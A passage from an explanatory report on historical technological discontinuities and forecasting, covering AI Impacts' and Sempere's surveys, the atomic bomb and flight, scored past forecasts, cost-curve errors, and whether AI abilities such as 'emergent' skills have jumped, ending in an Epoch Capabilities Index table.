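Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin did not put the decline in US syphilis cases or deaths even ten years ahead of trend, and deaths began their fastest fall slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely. Penicillin seems to have been little more effective than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take. The printing press put book production ahead of trend, but not by much more than the jumps in nearby centuries. It more clearly increased the rate of growth, cutting the doubling time for book production from 104 years to 43.

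### Bombs, cables and ceramics

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to not quite twice as powerful. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 five million times, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. The 1945 jump equals 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if growth before the bomb was exponential, and nearly four million years if it was linear, so the jump is large on either assumption.

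Nuclear weapons did not make destruction suddenly cheaper. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that, during World War II and probably for several years afterward, nuclear weapons cost about as much to manufacture as conventional explosives of the same power. Even with the cost of the Manhattan Project included, the first bombs were about as cost-effective as firebombing, and by 1950 they were ten times cheaper. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for small improvements on them. But even at the same cost, nuclear weapons were harder to defend against, since a country that could shoot down most of a fleet of bombers could still lose a city to one aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb.

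The telegraph shows how much the choice of measure matters. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by steamship. The crossing took over a week, and ships were getting faster by about a fifth of a knot a year. The first cable carried a short message at the equivalent of 455 knots, 32 times as fast as the best ship. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* adds that the cable lasted only six weeks.

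The second cable, in 1866, was 78 times as fast as the first, but it counts as a smaller jump because the trend before it included the first cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of data a technology could carry multiplied by the distance. A note on the page warns of uncorrected errors but says they probably don't affect this conclusion.

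Superconductors, by contrast, improved faster after a large jump, but progress at ordinary pressure soon stopped. The first of the new ceramic superconductors, in 1986, was only 26 years ahead of trend, although physicists had thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. The large jump came a year later, and AI Impacts found that the record temperature then rose by 5.7 K a year, fourteen times as fast as before. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record at ordinary pressure stood at 133 K (−220°F) for more than thirty years.

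Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace thinks a jump may therefore signal more fast progress, but warns that she checked this only quickly. Fast progress doesn't always follow a jump. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years, or a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

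### What the jumps had in common

Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose. AI Impacts had sixteen trends for such features, including ship size, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends that measured something closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton a worker could gin in a day, averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large.

In the First World War, for example, the German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, which meant firing shells 25 miles into the air. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but the army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. Similarly, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds.

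If AI, too, jumps less often in the areas where people put more effort into improving it, its overall usefulness should improve fairly smoothly, because companies compete fiercely to increase it. Abilities that nobody sells or tests could still jump. But six trends are not many, and Grace lists the link between effort and fewer jumps as an open question.

Two of the ten events came from new physical principles. Nuclear fission releases energy from a much stronger force than the one that holds molecules together, and YBCO belonged to a new class of superconductors. The equivalent for AI would be a far better method of learning than today's, which Yudkowsky's missing insight would provide. Yet the eight trends in basic physics were not especially prone to jumps, so new science doesn't reliably cause jumps.

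Very large projects may also cause jumps. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace (2015) asks whether the money caused the jump or the prospect of a jump attracted the money. If only a huge project could produce a bomb, spending a small amount each year would have made little sense.

AI companies already spend so much that a secret project would struggle to get far ahead just by spending more. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of technologies by Nuño Sempere, considered a five-year American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such a project would cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, but would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend. The largest projects have since become much more expensive, so there is less room for such a leap. Training compute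 has recently grown 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate a project with ten times the compute of its rivals would be less than two years ahead.

Some jumps happened when a technology first became good enough for a particular purpose. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, similar to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far nonstop until 1919, and by then sixteen years of progress had made them four times as fast as the liners, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

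The ballistic missile was even less likely to arrive gradually. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must first accelerate to about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in the team's data on carrying weapons across the Atlantic flew at 288 knots.

These two cases are good evidence that a technology can improve steadily and have little effect until its last part works. They apply to AI only where a partly capable system is of little use. An aeroplane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic is no use for crossing it, but a programmer can use an AI that does half the work.

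### Problems with the count

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its sample probably contains far more of them than a random set of trends would. It therefore calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how often similar technologies jump. It may also have missed some jumps because it studied certain trends only over short periods, but the bias from how it chose cases is probably larger.

The ten events produced fourteen large, robust jumps because some of the trends overlap and one event can affect several of them. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the jumps, since the team tracked three similar records for the height of structures.

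Sparse early data are another weakness. Before the 62.5-metre pyramid, the trend contains only three records, which rose from 5 to 13 metres over thousands of years. Evidence of a forgotten 40-metre tower would greatly reduce the jump. Two eighteenth-century cotton gins appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but this may be because the researchers don't know about earlier machines.

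A very slow trend can also make an ordinary improvement look enormous. When Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure in 1569, it was only about two metres taller than the previous record holder, but this still counted as more than a century of progress. The Eiffel Tower was nearly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the more recent trend for the tallest one still standing. The researchers didn't count the cathedral's jump as robust, and they counted the tower's as robust only against the trend for structures still standing.

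The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends on the curve used as the trend. The 400-year figure assumes exponential growth, but warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Some forecasters use similar curves for AI's time horizons, and on such a curve a sudden improvement would look like a smaller departure from trend. The growth that the warship curve predicted never came, which is a reason to be cautious about using such curves.

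Grace says more work might change her list of ten by one or two, but she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. That seems reasonable, since the bomb and the telegraph would make the list under almost any method. The exact sizes of the jumps are much less reliable.

A more basic objection is that a jump on a graph is not the same as a sudden effect on the world. One commenter on Sempere's survey argues that almost anything looks continuous if you dig through enough archives. Large ships may have developed gradually in Europe, but for the Aztecs their arrival was sudden. The commenter would rather ask whether a change came too suddenly for governments and other large groups to respond.

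The ten events differed in importance. Nuclear weapons changed world politics, while the Paris Gun was a military failure. The first telegraph cable set off celebrations in the streets and then stopped working. Grace's impression is that an invention's importance is only loosely related to whether it jumped ahead of trend. The number of such jumps is therefore only weak evidence about how suddenly AI will affect people's lives.

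### Sempere's survey

Sempere tried to avoid the main bias by starting from a list that wasn't made with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read about each, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He concluded that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big" (24% of all the technologies), including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

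Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to 10%. A researcher from the AI Impacts investigation replied that it had covered eight of the technologies and found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as probably having big jumps. If three in seven of his 12 big jumps would pass, the total is about five out of 50, or 10%.

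The survey has a less biased sample than AI Impacts' investigation but much rougher measurements. It has no numbers for most technologies, and Sempere admits that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. For example, his case for a jump in transistors relied partly on a type invented in 1959 that was easier to make small. But data collected by the economist William Nordhaus show that the cost of computation kept falling at practically the same rate when that type appeared.

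The researcher also pointed out that broad fields have more chances to jump than narrow ones. Robotics and condoms each count as one technology on Sempere's list, though robotics contains many separate technologies. AI is an especially broad field, so it has more chances than most. Many of the possible jumps would be in narrow uses, such as diagnosing cancer, and would be weak evidence of how close AI is to transforming the world.

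### From past jumps to a probability for AI

AI Impacts found an average of about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years, or 0.1% a year. Sempere reached the same figure with a different method. Leaving out printing, he found that technologies with a big jump took an average of 88 years to have their first, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That is roughly 1% a year. If only 10% of technologies ever have a large, robust jump, the overall rate is 0.1% a year.

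The agreement between AI Impacts' estimate and Sempere's is weaker evidence than it seems. Combining all the years in AI Impacts' data, instead of averaging across trends, lowers the rate of large jumps to 0.02% a year, because some trends include thousands of years with hardly any data. Sempere's 10% depends on a guess about how many jumps would meet a stricter standard. Large jumps seem to be real but uncommon, and 0.1% a year is a reasonable rough estimate for an ordinary technology.

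At that rate, one measure of AI has about a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade. With twenty independent measures, the chance that at least one jumps is about 18%. Many AI abilities improve together, so the true figure would be lower, and for most of the measures a jump might not matter. The estimate still depends heavily on how many measures a forecaster considers important.

Counting by years may also be misleading when progress is very fast. AI Impacts found that, on average, 14% of a trend's total progress came from large, robust jumps. If human-level AI is like any other level on such a trend, the chance of reaching it in a jump would be about 14%. This estimate is probably too high, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump and competition in AI is intense.

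Sempere raised his own estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point. If AI is going to have such a jump, he put the chance of it happening at about 2% a year. He based this on his forecasting experience and on the possibility that the language model GPT-3 had been a jump, and expected that more thought might change it substantially. Even if 30% is right, the jump could come well before or after AI reaches human level.

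The biggest difficulty is that a year of progress means much more in AI than in shipbuilding. If METR's time horizons double every four months, a ten-year jump is thirty doublings, or a billionfold increase. A three-year jump would take the horizon from 16 hours to about four work-years. That might be enough to transform the world, but it would not count as a moderate jump under AI Impacts' method. The historical record is therefore better evidence against a jump of a century than against a jump of two or three years, which could be enough for a sudden take-off.

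## Whether past breakthroughs were seen coming

AI Impacts measured how far inventions exceeded earlier trends, which shows how badly extrapolating those trends would have predicted them. Scientists and engineers often know things that the trends leave out. They may know that an invention is possible, when it will arrive or how large its effect will be, and they can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others.

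### The nuclear chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds for saying so, because physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them, nearly all the protons missed, and the equipment used far more energy than the few hits released.

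Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in *The Times* and looked for a way round the problem. The year before, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which nuclei don't repel because it has no electric charge. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. After eighty doublings, a single round would involve as many nuclei as there are in about half a kilogram of uranium.

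Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and the ones he investigated failed. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted evidence that neutrons had turned uranium into barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Szilard heard the news in January and asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that uranium might break into large pieces, but nobody had followed it up.

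Physicists still disagreed about whether fission would lead to a bomb. Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Experiments in New York and Paris that spring showed that fission releases extra neutrons. Niels Bohr then argued that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. He thought separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb was impractical. Frisch also wrote a review article playing down the danger of a bomb.

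In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need less than a kilogram of pure uranium-235. Earlier estimates for natural uranium had run to many tons. Their figure was too low by a factor of nearly a hundred, but even the true amount was small enough for an aircraft to carry. They expected an explosion equal to at least a thousand tons of dynamite and foresaw that the best defence would be to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb.

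Szilard foresaw the possibility of an atomic bomb almost twelve years before the first one, from a physical argument that was missing one fact. Nobody could have given a useful date, and Szilard himself had nearly given up days before the decisive result. The size of the effect was easier to predict. Physicists had known since the early study of radioactivity that atoms hold enormous energy, and in 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel about a war fought with atomic bombs in the 1950s. Once physicists knew that uranium could split, they could calculate from the masses of the nuclei how much energy would be released, but they could not have predicted the 1945 jump in explosive power from the history of explosives.

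### Powered flight

The best-known argument against aeroplanes came from Simon Newcomb, one of America's leading astronomers. In a 1901 magazine article, he pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. A machine big enough to carry a person would therefore be at a great disadvantage compared with a bird, and he thought it would need a new material or source of power. In October 1903 he added that an aeroplane must keep moving to stay up, so he couldn't see how it would land safely.

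Newcomb was right about the geometry, but geometry alone doesn't determine how large a machine can get before it is too heavy to fly. To work out that limit, he would have needed figures for the lift of real wings and the weight of real engines. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had better evidence, because his unmanned steam-powered models had flown more than half a mile in 1896.

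Even Wilbur Wright, who knew as much about powered flight as anyone alive, misjudged when it would come. In 1901 the Wright brothers' new glider produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect. Wilbur told a French audience in 1908 that he had said to his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, tested about two hundred wing shapes and found out what was wrong with their figures. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Wilbur made the remark after a discouraging summer and was recalling it seven years later, so it may not have been a considered forecast.

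The public took nearly five years to notice the Wrights' flights. The first published eyewitness account appeared in January 1905, in a magazine for beekeepers. By that October the brothers had flown 24 miles without landing. *Scientific American* doubted it a few months later, arguing that reporters would surely have found out about such a flight. The brothers were partly to blame, because they stopped flying for more than two years and avoided publicity while they looked for a buyer. Most doubts disappeared only when Wilbur flew before crowds in France in August 1908.

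Flight gave less warning than the atomic bomb in one respect. Physicists around the world knew about fission within weeks of its discovery, but most people interested in flight didn't know it had been achieved. A secretive AI company could delay news of a breakthrough in the same way, although customers would quickly notice anything it sold.

### What experts disagreed about beforehand

AI Impacts also compared how major inventions came about, including flight, the laser, penicillin and nuclear weapons. In nearly every case, experts disagreed about which methods would work up to the moment of success, sometimes about basic things. For example, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection.

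The comparison found three other patterns. The first version of a new device is usually too poor to have much practical value, as with the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic, which barely made it. Progress then often speeds up. Progress has usually also been fast before the first version, in ways that few outsiders noticed. Lasers, for example, made light far more intense than ever before, but explosive flash lamps from the Manhattan Project had already surpassed arc lamps in intensity 15 to 20 years earlier.

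If AI follows these patterns, a weak version of any important new ability should come before a strong one and give some warning. Theodore Maiman, for example, won the race to build the first laser with a simple design, while his rivals worked on designs that were more useful but harder to get right. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because the materials were so scarce and expensive that the Manhattan Project had little reason to build a useless one first. A training run that costs billions of dollars is somewhat similar, but AI companies can test small models cheaply before they train large ones.

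The researcher who made the comparison hadn't checked the patterns rigorously, and agreed with a critic that the sample relied too heavily on inventions that AI Impacts had already suspected of jumping ahead of trend. Computers, guns and mobile phones might show different patterns. A more serious weakness is that the sample includes only inventions that succeeded. Experts also disagree about inventions that never arrive, and if they disagree just as much before a failure as before a success, their disagreement doesn't help us predict which is coming. The comparison does refute the idea that a breakthrough must be far off because experts can't agree on how to achieve it.

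The same researcher distinguished uncertainty from confusion. The penicillin researchers mostly knew what they didn't know. They disagreed about how stable and effective the drug was, but agreed that the mould made something that killed bacteria. Flight may be a counterexample, since some experts were still arguing about how birds soar when the Wrights first flew.

### Scoring old forecasts

People can easily pick individual cases to suit an argument. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that came true, while skeptics list famous failures. A few researchers have instead scored whole collections of old forecasts.

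| Forecasts | Number | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations for 2000 | 100 | Up to 33 | Eight judges rated it "okay" or better on average | About 45% |
| Mixed technology forecasts | Several hundred in all | Up to 10 | It happened within 30% of the predicted waiting time | 38–39% |
| Mixed technology forecasts | (same collection) | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
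| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | 20–30 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |

The first list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge each forecast. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the panel's scale, which ran from "Bingo" for a remarkable success to "What?" for a forecast that made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

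Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They called the innovations on their main list "very likely" and said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, but fewer than half of the forecasts came true. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker. However, they also gave a separate list of less likely innovations, on which they would have bet at odds from five to one against to five to one on (probabilities of about 17% to 83%), so they must have thought the main list was more than 83% likely.

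Carie Mullins and her colleagues, who began by studying forecasts for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, compiled the mixed collection. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the forecasting method and the number of years ahead affected accuracy more than most other features. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so a simple correction, such as adding ten years to every date, would not work.

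The military forecasts look far better than the others. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took them from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. Most of the difference between the resulting 76% and the 14% in the table probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti tested whether forecasters knew what was coming, while Mullins and her colleagues also tested whether they knew when. If somebody predicted in 1995 that armies would have robot scouts in 2020, and a working one appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success. Mullins and her colleagues would count it as a failure, because they allowed only 7.5 years either side of the predicted date.

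The scoring was generous in other ways. The researchers left out forecasts that were too vague, dropped the forecasters' caveats and gave partial credit. The list also contains contradictory forecasts, so a planner reading the whole collection in 2000 wouldn't have known which to believe. For example, one source said that aircraft would not have laser weapons by 2020, while two others expected lasers that could shoot down aircraft.

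Forecasts about information technology did better than the rest in all three studies, however the studies scored them. In the 1967 list, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. The military forecasts scored 0.87 for sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye et al. found an advantage for computers and robotics that their data couldn't explain. Albright suggests that by 1967 computers and communications were already getting better and cheaper at a steady rate, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, adds that someone who extended the steady progress of 1966 in transport, medicine and materials would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

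Part of AI's progress follows a steady trend in computing power, which makes it more like the technologies that were forecast well. But the forecasters of 1967 largely understood how the devices they were predicting, such as satellite television, would work, and nobody has that kind of understanding of transformative AI.

### Forecasting from cost curves

Economists and engineers have tested cost trends much more thoroughly than any other kind. They take a product's costs up to some past year and check how well a simple rule predicts the later ones. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The rules included the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total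 number of units ever made doubles.

Wright's law gave the best predictions, though only slightly better than Moore's. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially, so total output doubles at regular intervals. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), confirmed that the difference is small and found that their errors usually go in the same direction. The rule that combined them fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice among the remaining rules.

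Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They assumed that each year the logarithm of a product's cost changes by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock. The shocks don't cancel out the following year, so a bad year leaves the cost permanently above its old path. The expected error is then:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

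The error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast cost and the actual cost. K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. In the last bracket, τ accounts for shocks adding up over time, and τ²/m accounts for error in the estimated trend, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. The middle fraction allows for uncertainty about K and is close to 1 unless m is very small.

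The data for solar panels covered 33 years, during which the cost fell by about 10% a year, with a typical shock of 15%. For ten years ahead, the formula gives 0.15² × 32/30 × (10 + 100/33), or 0.31. The square root is 0.56, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.75 in cost. The actual errors across the 53 technologies studied were larger, apparently because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. The last column of the table allows for this carryover.

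| Years ahead | Forecast cost (now = 100) | Typical error, separate shocks | Typical error, shocks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 61 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | 37 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 2.1 |
| 20 | 14 | Factor of 2.4 | Factor of 3.3 |

A forecast that could easily be wrong by a factor of two is still useful when the expected change is nearly threefold. Farmer and Lafond gave only a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They tested their method on more than six thousand forecasts of up to twenty years, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as predicted. At the longest ranges, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Experts did much worse on American nuclear power, underestimating its cost by a factor of about three for several decades.

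Short records make the errors much larger. With only five years of data on solar panels, the typical ten-year error with separate shocks would be a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.75. Once a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, errors in the estimated trend outweigh the accumulated shocks. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019. If they behave like costs, which nobody has shown, forecasts beyond about 2033 depend mostly on whether the measured growth rate is right. Faster-improving technologies also had larger yearly shocks, and AI is improving faster than almost anything in the data.

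The formula assumes that the underlying rate of improvement stays constant. This may be reasonable only over about fifty years or less, since Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods. But forecasts that extend an accelerating trend can also be badly wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal mining to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would become practically infinite by 2025.

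### What the scores leave out

People remember Rutherford's "moonshine" because he was eminent and soon looked foolish. They mostly forget the scientists who correctly dismissed inventions that never worked. A physicist who rejected every proposed source of unlimited power in 1933 would have been right about nearly all of them. Flight and the bomb are both inventions that worked, so these cases alone make experts look worse at prediction than they are.

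Cost curves have a similar problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that weren't clearly getting cheaper, including nuclear power, whose cost was rising. They could identify those 13 only in hindsight. Somebody making a forecast in 1960 might have expected nuclear power to get cheaper, and the results would leave out that error. Their aim was to study technologies that were improving, and their main results changed little when they varied which technologies they included. But the published error is a fair guide only for a technology that will keep improving.

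Vague forecasts are hard to score. In 1964 a group of forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by then, but it is unclear whether that counts. Muehlhauser found that forecasters also rarely say how confident they are, and that researchers seldom have a simple method to compare the forecasts with. A list of easy predictions can therefore score better than a list of harder ones. Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoid most of these problems, but the results he published in 2005 mostly cover forecasts of five years or less.

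Forecasters tend to score their own predictions generously. On his blog Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues gave themselves 67%, and that Ray Kurzweil gave himself 78%. He was disconcerted to find that Albright's independent panel had given Kahn and Wiener less than half. The forecasts differed, so generous scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the breakthroughs predicted by *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record.

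None of these scores covers inventions that nobody predicted, so a list of forecasts could be 90% correct and still leave out the most important invention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study. They consider failing to predict a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes, because an enemy might get the missed weapon first.

The studies also contain almost nothing about effects. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on a 1968 book of predictions for 2018. She found that most of the predicted machines had arrived, but with consequences "wildly different" from those expected. Frisch and Peierls predicted effects better because an explosion's main effect follows from physics, while a communications network's effects depend on how millions of people use it.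 AI is more like the network, unless it becomes powerful enough to act without people.

Forecasters have done best at predicting the cost of steadily improving products, up to ten or even twenty years ahead, provided they allowed for large errors. Specialists have also been fairly good at naming the information technologies that would exist in twenty or thirty years, but their dates were poor beyond a decade. For inventions that needed a discovery, like the atomic bomb, a predicted date meant little until somebody had made the discovery. Events then moved quickly, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's fission experiment. If transformative AI needs only more of what companies are already doing, trends should give a rough date. If it needs a discovery, the people closest to it may be as wrong about the date as Wilbur Wright was about powered flight.

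## Whether AI abilities have jumped so far

Older inventions are only a rough guide to how AI will progress, but there are now several years of AI test scores to examine. Those scores include many sudden rises. Some reflect a real jump in ability, while others come from steady progress that doesn't show up in the scores until late.

Suppose a task has ten steps and an AI model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it has an 80% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it completes the task 11% of the time (0.80¹⁰). If that chance rises to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time.

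| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Someone who looks only at the right-hand column sees almost no change as the model goes from 0.50 to 0.70, and then a sudden jump.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they had 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

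Their most striking case was Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what words mean in different sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much training compute.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of score creates most of these jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L, as in the table above. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting wrong digits, instead of giving credit only for perfect answers, the sudden gains became gradual. They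 also set many more problems and found that even the smallest models sometimes got perfect answers, but too rarely for a short test to detect.

Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect. A model gets full marks once it gives the right answer the highest probability, so a tiny change in its probabilities can turn a wrong answer into a right one. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. This figure is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment, because it depends on how many of the tests used those scoring methods.

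Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't tell from this when the scores would rise.

A jump that comes from how a task is scored can still matter, because someone who needs a ten-step job done has little use for a model that usually gets eight steps right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such a jump can be predictable if someone measures the individual steps.

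Later researchers found jumps that remain even when scoring isn't all-or-nothing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. The same happened with two continuous scores, including one that Schaeffer's team had used to show jumps disappearing.

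Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models in a range of sizes, and models of the same size differed only in their random starting points. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that hadn't, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size might see several failures and then a sudden success.

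The two groups remained when the team used a continuous score. They also appeared when the team partly reset an existing language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored at about chance or better. The successful copies had mostly learned how to answer in the required format.

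If large models behave the same way, a company that can afford only one training run at the largest size can't measure the chance of success in advance. But the evidence comes from small models and simple skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still can't reliably tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

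Individual skills can jump without causing a sudden take-off. If a thousand skills each appear abruptly but at different times, overall ability rises smoothly. Telling whether many skills have jumped together requires a broader measure than tests of single skills.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI introduced it with nearly 40 benchmarks and has since added more. Much like an IQ score, the index estimates ability from results on tests of differing difficulty. A simple average wouldn't work, because old tests become too easy and few models have been tested on all of them.

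Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index based on mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model with ability one unit higher has a 73% chance. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. Epoch then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

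The table shows the record-holders since GPT-4, except for three that beat the previous record by less than half a point. The scores come from Epoch AI's data for summer 2026, except the last one, for GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch published in September.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
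| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
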